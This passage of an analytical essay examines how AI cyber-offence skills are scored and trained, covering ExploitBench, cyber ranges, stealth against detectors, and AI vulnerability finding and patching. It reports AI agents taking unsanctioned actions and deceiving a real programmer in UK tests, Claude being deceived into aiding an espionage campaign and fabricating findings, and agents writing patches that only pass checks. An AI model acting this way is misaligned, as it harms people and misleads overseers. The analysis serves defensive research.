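Suppose the evaluators know of four flaws and the model submits six inputs. Three trigger the same known flaw, one triggers another known flaw, one triggers a new flaw and one does nothing. Without the two duplicates, there are four submissions, of which three are valid:

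precision = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

The new flaw brings the number of known flaws to five, and the model found three of them:

recall = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60

score = 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45

A model that submitted only the easiest flaw would have perfect precision but a recall of 1 ÷ 4, so it would score 0.25. Under the "any crash" rule, it would have received full marks. ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning Environments for Autonomous Cybersecurity Testing* (2026), a summary of the talk, gives precision as the number of verified flaws divided by the number of submissions. If duplicates count as submissions, precision falls to 3 ÷ 6 and the score to 0.30. Counting them would also discourage the model from submitting the same flaw repeatedly.

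Recall is the less reliable of the two measures, because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. A model can score 1.0 by finding every flaw on the list and still miss others. Grouping crashes by flaw can also go wrong, since one flaw may cause crashes in several places and two flaws may cause crashes in the same place. Brumley accepts that deciding which crashes count as the same flaw takes careful design.

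Such tasks can still be produced in large numbers. Brumley says that his team has supplied some companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month, built from newly discovered flaws in open-source software. Because these flaws have not been published, a model cannot have memorised published solutions to them. The 10,000 figure comes from the supplier and does not measure how varied the environments are or how much models learn from them. Brumley adds that security experts are still needed to build the checkers and read the models' attempts.

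### From a crash to control of the program

There are several steps between crashing a program and fully controlling it, and a checker can test for each. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the process into 16 steps and tests models on 41 known flaws in V8. The model receives the official fix, so it does not have to discover the flaw. V8's usual protections stay on, including a sandbox meant to keep an attacker who has corrupted some of V8's memory from reaching the rest of the program.

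The results below show the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model completed at least one step in the group, using the best results from three attempts.

| What the checker confirms | Steps | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty code ran | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| The flaw caused a crash, a memory error or a different exit from the fixed version | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 |
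| The model controls memory inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| The model can locate or control memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| The model can redirect the program | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| The model's own code ran | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

To check whether a model can read a part of memory, the checker places a random number there and requires the exploit to return it. The exploit is very unlikely to guess the number. The checker repeats the test three times with new numbers and a different memory layout, and gives credit only if the exploit succeeds every time. This rule denied credit to 429 submissions that relied on fixed memory addresses. It also rejects real exploits that work only some of the time, which Lee and Brumley accept on purpose. To confirm that the model's own code ran, the checker requires the code to set a random label in the operating system, which ordinary JavaScript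 cannot do.

ExploitGym uses its hidden flag for the same purpose. The flag works on many kinds of software, and any route to running code counts. ExploitBench's test accepts only code that runs in the part of the browser engine that a malicious website would have to attack, so a pass is closer to a real attack on a browser. But the test is specific to V8, so another engine would need its own version.

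The intermediate steps are also useful for training. If the only reward is for running code, a model that never gets that far learns nothing. With partial credit, if four attempts out of 16 gained control inside the sandbox, training could reinforce those four. The developer still has to decide how much to reward each step. The first two steps, for example, are easy for a model that can read the official fix, so a large reward for them would teach it little. The steps are useful for measurement too. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study of AI agents, reports separately how often the agents get beyond the sandbox, because many models stop just short of that.

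Accounts of the ExploitBench results differ. In the paper, dated 15 May 2026, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 did so on none in the standard set-up and on one with OpenAI's own coding tool. Brumley's article, published four days later, gives two for GPT-5.5. The talk gives 30 of 41 (73%) for Mythos Preview and 68% for GPT-5.5, which would be 28 flaws. It also reports that both models triggered 39 of the flaws, more than in the paper's standard set-up.

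The written version of the talk notes the conflicting results for GPT-5.5 but cannot explain them. The paper is the better source because it states that each model had three attempts of up to 300 turns, each turn being one round of reasoning and one action. More attempts or different software around the model could account for some of the gap. Even with a reliable checker, which gives the same submission the same score every time, a model's overall result depends on how many attempts it gets and what tools it has.

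Checking an ExploitBench submission takes from a few hundredths of a second to a few seconds. An attempt by Mythos Preview cost about $204 on average, so a group of 16 attempts would cost more than $3,200. The checker required about 1,000 lines of additional code inside V8 and a way to rebuild each old version exactly.

The premise that a program can check whether attackers have reached their goals therefore holds up well for reproducing a known flaw, controlling memory and running code. But the essays understate the work needed to set up these checks. Someone has to decide which flaw counts, which defences stay on and how much control is enough, and then build a checker that tests for exactly that.

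## Attackers' goals that are hard to check

Attackers usually want more than to run code on the target, and flags, crashes and exploit tests don't measure whether they would achieve their other goals. A spy may need to read a ministry's email for a year without anyone noticing. A criminal gang needs data that a victim will pay to keep private, and it needs to hide its members' identities from the police.

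| Goal | What a checker would have to observe | Form | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work reliably on varied systems | The result on each kind of system | Universal, but a sample gives a fair estimate | At once |
| Keep access for months | Whether access survives updates, new passwords and replaced machines | Universal over the whole period | At the end of the period |
| Avoid unwanted damage | Everything the attack changed, inside the target and outside it | Universal | Partly at once |
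| Deceive a person | Whether a real person believed the deception | Existential, if one victim is enough | Minutes to days |
| Pick out the data that matters | Whether the data is useful to whoever wanted it | A judgement of value | When someone uses the data |
| Hide who is responsible | What every investigator concludes from all the evidence | Universal | Perhaps years later |
| Stay unnoticed | Every person and tool that might notice | Universal | Perhaps months later |

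Of these goals, reliability can be checked most like an ordinary exploit. A developer can run an attack on 50 differently configured machines and use the share of successes as the score. ExploitBench does a little of this by repeating each test with new memory layouts. Lasting access is harder to check because training needs thousands of attempts, and each would take months. A simulator could cover six months in an hour, but its designers would have to choose the events, and the model would learn to survive only those.

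A flag looks the same however many other machines the model broke on the way, so it can't be used to measure damage. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and one model tried to deceive a real programmer. AISI explains that a typical goal in these tests is to find a protected piece of data. A checker that looked only for the data would have missed all 19 actions.

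Deceiving people to gain access, known as social engineering, is existential in the logical sense when deceiving one gullible employee is enough. It is hard to check because the checker has to include a person. Researchers can measure such effects, and AISI published large-scale experiments on AI persuasion in *Science* in December 2025. But a training run like Xiaomi's makes far too many attempts for a developer to find a new person to deceive each time. Another AI model could play the victim, but the model in training might then learn to fool AIs rather than people.

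A developer can make the search for valuable data checkable by planting one important file among thousands of unimportant ones, like the flag in a capture-the-flag exercise. But the value of real data depends on what the attacker's client already knows and wants.

Of these goals, hiding who is responsible is probably the least suited to training. A program can look for particular clues, but it cannot predict what a government will conclude after combining them with its other intelligence. An attacker might still become harder to identify without practising for it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw one AI model build on a different model's progress against the same target, and they note that such "piggy-back" attacks could complicate attribution.

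### Staying unnoticed

Stealth is the defender's problem in reverse. Being caught proves that an attacker has failed, but hearing nothing does not prove success.

A developer can put detectors into the training network and withhold the reward whenever one of them raises an alarm. The check is then quick and automatic, but it covers only the detectors in the simulation. Suppose a company has ten independent ways of noticing an intruder, each of which catches 10% of a model's attacks, and the simulator includes three of them. (The numbers are invented.)

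chance of passing the simulator = 0.9³ ≈ 73%

chance of going unnoticed at the company = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Fewer than half of the rewarded attacks would therefore go unnoticed at the company. The checker passes every attack that the company would miss, but it also passes about 58% of those the company would notice, a gap of 0.42 between the two pass rates. The errors are systematic, because they always come from the same seven missing detectors. Training could cope with a gap of this size if the errors were random. If the model learned to evade the three simulated detectors perfectly and nothing else, its training score would rise from 73% to 100%, while its real chance of going unnoticed would rise only from 35% to 48%. That chance would rise further if the skill carried over to other detectors, but nobody can tell from the training score whether it has.

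Saghir makes a similar point about defenders, arguing that every simplification in a simulator, such as a missing piece of security software or an unmodelled human habit, leaves a gap that real attackers can exploit. An attacker trained in the simulator would also be unprepared for whatever it left out. Developers can at least install real detection software in a simulator, but it is much harder to simulate an analyst who finds a login odd and phones a colleague to ask about it.

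The security company Irregular does score evasion, which it defines as avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools. The table combines the average success rates from two Irregular reports, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because the reports give different figures for it.

| Skill | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol (earlier report) | GPT-5.6 Sol (later report) | GPT-6 Astra |
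|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking networks | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |

Evasion scores stayed just above 50% across three models, while scores for the other two skills started high and reached 100%. Over the same period, the models got better at longer operations. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. We would expect this pattern if training improved the checkable skills and neglected stealth.

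It is weak evidence, though. The whole set has only 22 tasks, and the evasion tasks may be harder than the others. OpenAI may also have chosen not to train its models to evade detection. The evasion tasks are scored automatically, so a developer could probably train on similar tasks. Low scores on them therefore suggest that the difficulty of checking stealth is not the only thing limiting it.

Speed may be part of the explanation. In *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular found that the model did worse when it had to make quick decisions, and inferred that its skills would transfer less well to operations where avoiding detection is critical. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* still lists operational security (not giving oneself away) among the limits on real-world use.

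### What cyber ranges leave out

Cyber ranges resemble real operations more than single exploits do, because the model has to link many steps across several machines. AISI planned early on to include defences in its ranges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticised capture-the-flag contests for representing defensive monitoring poorly and described ranges with defensive tools.

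One of the ranges that AISI was using in April 2026, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warns that the ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for actions that would set off alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. It promised ranges with active monitoring, detection software on each machine and real-time responses to intrusions. In July AISI still listed the same omissions.

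AISI has since kept part of that promise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines but had no SOC, and neither people nor AI responded to intrusions. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and one important Windows protection was switched off for technical reasons.

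By the end of 2026 these ranges had gained automated defences but still had no active defenders. An alert team would have had time to investigate and cut the intruder off, because the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy also had no real users, so the models had nobody to deceive and no ordinary work to disrupt. Their goal was to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which a program can check as easily as a flag. The result is strong evidence that models can find their own way through a protected network, but it provides little evidence about whether they can do so without being noticed.

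Sperisen and colleagues call for adding defenders, but point out that such tests are far more complex to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model that beats a tired analyst may not beat a good one. If these tests were used for training, the reward would be noisy as well as expensive.

Safety also limits how realistic tests can be. In the July tests, AISI had given its agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and some agents used it to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. A range without the open internet is safer, but it is less useful for testing anything that depends on the outside world, including deception.

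### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

People still handle some parts of real attacks themselves. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

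Claude also made the group's work harder because, according to Anthropic, it "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to validate every claimed result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Training might correct the mistake of reporting false login details, because a checker could test whether they work and refuse to reward those that don't. Presenting public information as secret is harder to check, because the checker would need to know what is public and what the client cares about. Claude sorted stolen data by its likely intelligence value, but people made the final decision about what to take. They also decided when to move from scouting to attacking and whether to use stolen logins. They may have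 kept these decisions because Claude judged them badly, or because they wanted control. Evidence suggests the group later handed its access to other teams for longer operations, so lasting access was not left to the AI alone.

The campaign did not stay hidden either. The operators had persuaded Claude to help by posing as employees of legitimate security firms, but Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity. An attacker training against simulated company networks could easily leave out this kind of detection, because it came from the AI's supplier rather than from any of the victims.

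Anthropic is the main source for this account, and it could see only how the group used Claude. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the group relied on familiar hacking tools, which defenders already have protections against. The overstatement came from a 2025 model, and later models may overstate less. Anthropic's report is better evidence of how people and AI divided the work in 2025 than of what AI cannot do.

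### Attackers who need only a quick success

Many attackers can do harm without achieving most of these goals. A thief who copies a database in two hours only has to finish before anyone intervenes, not stay unnoticed for ever. This replaces a universal goal, whose answer comes late, with an existential goal that has a deadline, and a program can easily check whether a deadline was met. Criminals who attack in bulk also lose little when an attempt fails, as Zhuo and colleagues argued. If an automated attack works on 1% of 5,000 poorly defended firms, it has 50 victims, even if all 4,950 failed attempts are noticed.

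*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses and their tools gave them no new abilities, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous. This supports the view that attackers can manage without the harder skills, though it is not evidence that verifiable rewards caused the rise. An NCSC official gave a different reason for expecting attackers to benefit, which is that they can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

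The reply works less well for extortion than for simple theft. An extortionist must find data that the victim cares about, persuade the victim to pay and avoid arrest. Some of these goals are hard to check in training, although a gang can leave those to people and use AI only for the break-in.

The training argument therefore applies best to criminals who attack many weakly defended targets, want a quick result and can tolerate frequent failure. It applies partly to extortion gangs. It applies least to spies and saboteurs who must stay inside one well-defended network for months, because their success depends mostly on goals that no checker can score promptly. They can still gain from better exploits if they have skilled people to do the rest of the work.

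## Finding vulnerabilities, a checkable skill that both sides use

Even an attacker who wants only a quick break-in needs a way in, often an unfixed software flaw. Defenders look for the same flaws with the same methods. An input that crashes a program can go into a bug report or become the first step of an exploit, and a sanitizer reports the crash the same way regardless of who found it. The apparent size of the attackers' training advantage therefore depends on whether finding flaws counts as attack.

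### One flaw, two paths

On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Tong found it with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source software. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts on curl lead developer Daniel Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, a malicious server could interrupt an upload so that curl deleted its record of the transfer but kept the record's address. The server could then fill the freed memory with its own data and make curl run the attacker's code.

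Using the flaw would take much more work. The victim has to upload about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server, which needs a valid certificate. The attacker has to know the victim's type of processor and predict how curl will arrange its memory, which varies with the version of Linux and the application. Only about 23 bytes of the attacker's data will fit. Stenberg expects most attempts to cause nothing worse than a crash. But the attacker needs only one suitable victim, and a program can test each attempt by checking whether the attacker's code ran.

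curl's developers confirmed the report within hours, wrote a fix and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report, and also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities. Users remained exposed until they installed it. A published fix even helps attackers, who can study the changed code to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not updated. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes the same problem with the Chrome browser. Google needs one or two days for triage (deciding whether a report is real and how urgent it is), fixing, testing and release, but the fix does nothing until the user restarts the browser.

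| Step | Who does it | Can a program check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger the flaw | Both sides | Yes, by running the input |
| Take control of the program | Attacker | Yes, on a test machine |
| Make the exploit work on victims' machines | Attacker | Partly, by trying a sample of set-ups |
| Triage the report | Defender | Partly: rerunning the input confirms the fault, but its severity is a judgement |
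| Fix the flaw | Defender | Partly: rerunning the input shows only that this input no longer works |
| Release the fix | Defender | Yes |
| Install it | Users | Yes, on machines that an organisation manages |

Fixes are slow to release and install for reasons that a better training signal for models would not change, such as users putting off restarting their browsers. Even if every step could be checked perfectly, the defender's process would be longer than the attacker's, and defenders ideally have to complete it for every flaw.

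### Attack, defence or both

Saghir's essay counts finding vulnerabilities as offence, since it treats "does a vulnerability exist?" as the attacker's question. On that view, the asymmetry looks large, because attackers have good checkers for finding and exploiting flaws, while defenders are left with repair, detection and the hopeless task of showing that no flaws remain.

If finding vulnerabilities counts as a skill that both sides use, rewarding a model for crashing programs trains it for both attack and defence. The comparison is then between exploitation and the defensive tasks of repair and detection. The asymmetry would be smaller but would remain, because exploits still have better checkers than patches or alerts. Xiaomi's security tasks all reward the model for triggering a known flaw, so they would no longer count as evidence that training favours attack.

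The DARPA contest that Epp cited shows how much the classification matters. DARPA has since corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, which raises the percentages. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). If finding flaws counts as offence, offence scored 18 percentage points higher than defence. If it counts as a shared skill, the relevant figure is the proportion of found flaws that the systems patched, which is 43 of 54, or about 80%. There is no attack score to compare this with because, as Brumley points out, the contest measured crashes and not control of the target.

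Developers sometimes train the two skills together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved defenders that OpenAI trained both to find unknown flaws and to chain exploits together. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it was built on, at turning known flaws into exploits in ExploitGym. It was also better at finding new flaws and judging their severity. But it did worse on a test that combined finding flaws with writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports. The extra training therefore seems to have helped least with reporting, which matters much more to defenders than to attackers.

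### Attacking your own software first

If attackers can search for flaws automatically, so can the software's owner. In AISI's test of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which cost about $12,500, and models kept making progress as the budget grew. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, infers from this that a defender has to spend more on finding exploits than attackers will. Developers would add a hardening stage after writing and reviewing code, in which agents attack the program until the money runs out. Companies that rely on the same open-source software could share the cost, although popular software is also worth more to attackers.

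The test is weak evidence for this because it measured how far models got through a simulated network, not whether they kept finding new flaws in the same program. The price of an attack is also changing. Crosley reports in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that by July AISI had counted four publicly released closed models that had finished the range, plus one whose weights anyone can download.

A simple model shows how thorough the defender's search must be. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws. The defender finds and fixes each one with probability d, and an attacker who searches independently finds each one with probability a. Then

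chance that the attacker finds a flaw the defender missed = 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))²⁰

If a = 0.5 and d = 0.9, the chance is 64%, so an attacker will probably still get in after the defender has removed about nine flaws in ten. If the defender's search improves to d = 0.99, the chance falls below 10%. (The numbers are invented.)

An attacker is less likely to succeed if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Google Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI* compared Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, with a fuzzer called Fuzzilli. Over six months, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities in V8 and Fuzzilli found 37. Only 25% of the bugs overlapped, although further experiments put the figure nearer 60%. Two people using similar AI models may find even more of the same bugs. etn.se's *New problem* reports that reports of the same flaw can arrive several days in a row. A defender who first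 runs the tools attackers are likely to use can therefore expect to remove many of the flaws they would find, and can remove more by using other methods too.

Saghir calls Breunig's thesis "half-right", because running an attack agent against your own system shows whether the agent can find a bug, not whether the system is safe, and confusing the two gives a false sense of security. curl's experience supports this. The scan described in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), another of Stenberg's posts, covered 178,000 lines of code in May and found one real vulnerability. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. Some of those may have been introduced after the scan, which is another reason not to treat one scan as proof of safety.

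However, Breunig's proposal requires only that finding the next flaw costs an attacker more than the flaw is worth, not that anyone prove the program is safe. This is a much weaker goal than removing every flaw, and a more useful one for most organisations. But defenders can only guess what attackers will pay, and a government may pay far more than a criminal.

### What the searches have found

Big Sleep's first real discovery was a flaw in the database engine SQLite. Google Project Zero (2024) reported it to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release. In July 2025, Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had helped find another SQLite flaw that only attackers had known about and were about to use. The next month, Google published 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities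 found by its Big Sleep AI*.

In 2026, Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150 of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. AI helped find and fix them. It now drafts fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities, and other agents criticise the drafts and write tests before a developer reviews them. Big Sleep and CodeMender, another Google tool, also check new code daily, and in May they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

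Project Glasswing is Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also runs its own scans of open-source software and publishes running totals. The table compares these totals with the ones that the security company Trail of Bits tracks for Patch the Planet, part of OpenAI's Daybreak programme for defenders.

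| Programme | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans, 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the May totals, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November ones. The two companies' shares are not directly comparable. Patch the Planet's total includes reports that maintainers rejected, but the programme also supplies engineers who review findings and help to patch them (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*, 2026). Outside that programme, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater privileges, three critical flaws in a popular database and at least five flaws in a mobile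 operating system.

Some critics distrust Anthropic's data. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and objected that Anthropic was withholding details. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found many discrepancies in the public ledger after five months, though it considers AI tools very useful for finding flaws. In May, Anthropic attributed the low share of patched flaws partly to the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before publication, and partly to patches that maintainers had released without announcing them. It also acknowledged a real shortage of people to deal with the reports. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

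The low share is poor evidence that models are worse at patching flaws than at finding them, because it depends heavily on who does the patching. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, but open-source projects often depend on volunteers.

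Anthropic's totals also show that discoveries are harder to check than a crash test suggests. By November, its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. Anthropic describes this human review as the bottleneck in disclosure. The firms judged 94.2% of those they reviewed to be real, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers may decide not to fix. The models' severity ratings were less reliable. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and had confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical.

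### Reports without proof

An AI model can quickly write a convincing report of a flaw that does not exist. A maintainer who receives a report without a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw, has to study the code and try to find one. If that fails, the report may be false, or the maintainer may have missed the right input. The sender can save the maintainer this work by attaching the proof.

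curl had paid for reports of real vulnerabilities since 2019. Low-quality AI reports became so common during 2025 that the project stopped paying at the end of January 2026, a decision Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). By April the problem had changed. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that almost all involved AI, and that 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, about the same as before AI reports became common. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg in May describing more than one report a day. The developers were so overloaded that they refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July.

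AI reports now often come with a working demonstration. Stenberg says producing one used to be a complicated part of the reporter's job and now takes a prompt or two. These demonstrations have removed most of the false reports, but developers still have to judge the true ones. In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, each with an input or script to reproduce it. The developers accepted five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The change suggested in the remaining report would have created the flaw it described.

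A proof of vulnerability therefore confirms that a program misbehaves, but not that the misbehaviour matters. Stenberg complains of AI reports that combine options in ways no real application would. A model rewarded for every crash would learn to produce more of these reports. Such a reward accurately identifies faults, but it produces many systematic false accepts when the aim is to find flaws worth fixing. This is less of a problem for attackers, because they can discard any fault that does not lead to an exploit.

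curl's response shows what the volume of reports can cost. Since 26 October the project has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that more people can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers longer to use them before a fix is released.

### Flaws that cause no crash

Many serious flaws cause no error that a sanitizer could report. The program runs as written, but its code lets people do things they should not be allowed to do. Anthropic's list includes a flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let an attacker skip the login and gain administrator rights. Another, in the workflow software Temporal, let users of one workspace change or delete work belonging to another. Trail of Bits lists a flaw in Boulder, software that issues website certificates, that let a deactivated account place orders.

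Business-logic errors are similar. If an online shop refunds the same order twice, the error corrupts no memory and the server keeps running. The second refund is a fault only because the shop allows one refund per order, and a checker cannot catch it unless someone has written that rule down.

Developers can build checkers for particular rules. To test permissions, they can create two accounts, hide a flag in one and reward the model if it reads the flag while logged in to the other. To test refunds, they can compare the shop's balance with what it should be. But each check covers one rule in one program, whereas a sanitizer works on thousands of programs without anyone explaining what they are for. OSS-Fuzz has no comparable supply of permission flaws, so training tasks of this kind take more work to produce.

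AI models found the permission flaws in these lists anyway. They may have trained on checkers like the ones just described, or general skill at reading code may have been enough. If the lack of a checker does slow models down here, it slows attackers and defenders alike. Defenders have one advantage, because they know what their software is supposed to allow. Google now encourages Chrome's developers to write this down in files that its AI agents read before they search for flaws, and a separate critic agent uses the same files to judge what they find.

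## Judging whether a patch is correct

A patch has to remove a flaw and keep the program working properly, but a bad patch can pass all the usual checks. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) describes a faulty patch for OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. An OpenSC function converted a name to a number and used the number as a position in a list, without checking that the list was that long. The patch should reject only numbers that are too large, but a misplaced "not" makes it reject every valid name as well, which disables the feature. The patched program builds, no longer crashes and passes the project's tests, because none of them covers what this function does with a valid name.

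### What each check establishes

Let H be the set of inputs that trigger the flaw and O the set of ordinary inputs. A correctly patched program P has to meet two goals:

∀x ∈ H: P handles x safely

∀x ∈ O: P(x) = I(x)

Here I(x) is the output the developers intend for input x. Both goals cover every possible input, but a checker can usually try only a sample. Checking the second goal also requires knowing the intended output, which developers rarely write down in full.

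| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The program builds | The change is valid code | Whether the change does anything useful |
| The original PoV no longer works | This one input is now harmless | Other inputs that reach the same flaw |
| Variant PoVs fail too | The patch blocks a range of harmful inputs | Variants that nobody generated |
| The project's tests pass | The features that the tests cover still work | Features without tests |
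| Fuzzing the patched program finds nothing new | No input caused a crash in the time allowed | Rare crashes, and wrong answers without a crash |
| Outputs match those of a reference fix | The patch behaves like a known repair on the inputs tried | Other inputs, and mistakes in the reference fix |

Researchers in automated repair encountered wrong patches that passed their checks long before AI agents existed. In *SoK*, a survey of automated vulnerability repair, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) call a patch plausible if it passes the available security checks but may still not fix the flaw. GenProg, a tool from 2009, produced many such patches. It copied, moved and deleted lines of a program until the program passed its tests, and in 2012 its developers reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs. When Zichao Qi and colleagues at MIT re-examined the patches in 2015, they found correct repairs for only two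 of the bugs. Most of the plausible patches amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

The cause was test-suite overfitting, which means fitting a patch to the tests instead of to the intended behaviour. If the tests include the failing input but few examples of the feature working properly, the simplest way to pass them is to remove the feature.

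### Guarding the crash and leaving the cause

AI agents rarely write patches as crude as GenProg's, but they make a related mistake. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler translates a Ruby program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine (VM) runs. Both must follow the same rule for passing arguments to a function. If there are 14 or fewer arguments, the compiler puts each in its own slot, but if there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array and passes that in a single slot.

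The crash happens in four steps:

1. A Ruby program assigns a value to part of a string, using 13 ordinary arguments. A keyword argument and the assigned value take up two more slots, which makes 15.
2. The compiler should pack the arguments, but it compares the 13 ordinary ones with a limit of 14 when the limit should be 13. It leaves them unpacked.
3. The VM counts 15 arguments, expects an array and treats the first argument as the array's address.
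4. The VM reads memory that it should not, and the sanitizer reports a crash there.

mruby's developers corrected the limit in the compiler. The agent instead added a guard in the VM, at the place where the crash occurred, to confirm that the first argument was an array before unpacking it. This stops the original PoV but leaves two faults. Other parts of the VM read arguments in the same way, so a similar assignment to part of an array still causes an illegal read. And if the first argument happens to be a genuine array, the guard lets it through and the VM unpacks it as if it held the whole list of arguments. The program then gives a wrong answer without crashing. A variant PoV would expose the first fault, but exposing the second requires comparing the program's output with the right answer.

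The crash report makes this mistake more likely, because it lists only the functions that were running when the program crashed, and the compiler had already finished by then. The mruby task comes from SEC-bench, a benchmark of 300 known flaws that checks patches only against the original PoV. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the SEC-bench tasks. In 92 tasks, the developers' fix lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, but 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks still changed a listed function.

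Some of the other successes may have come from memory. Shen and colleagues found that 25% of the patches by three agents were nearly the same as the developers' published ones. When the underlying models were given only the relevant code and could not explore the program, the share was 11%.

### What stricter checks find

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to make both shortcuts harder. They took known flaws from ARVO's collection, keeping only those whose fix lay outside the functions in the crash report. They moved each flaw into a newer version of the same program and rewrote the surrounding code so that the published patch no longer fitted. They also reviewed every official fix by hand and dropped those that did not address the cause, such as one to Skia, a graphics library, that only changed the format of the fuzzer's inputs. The benchmark has 213 tasks from 32 projects written in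 C or C++.

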